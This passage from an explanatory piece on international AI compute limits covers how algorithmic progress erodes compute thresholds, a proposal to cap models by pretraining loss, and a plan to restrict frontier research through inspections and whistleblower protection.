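Better algorithms also threaten the agreement. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in about four years, and could then escape the ban. At MIRI's fastest rate, that drop would take little more than a year. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored chips might soon be enough for dangerous AI. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most of the year's models, and that its strongest could have used more computing power.

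Limits could instead depend on what a model can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for laboratories to pause at agreed levels of "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This would account for better algorithms, but it would miss abilities that a model gains in later training. A foreign government would also need a way to check the numbers.

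Scher and colleagues propose restricting both computing power and research into more capable general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and protect those who reported violations. Neither great power could do that inside the other's laboratories without consent.
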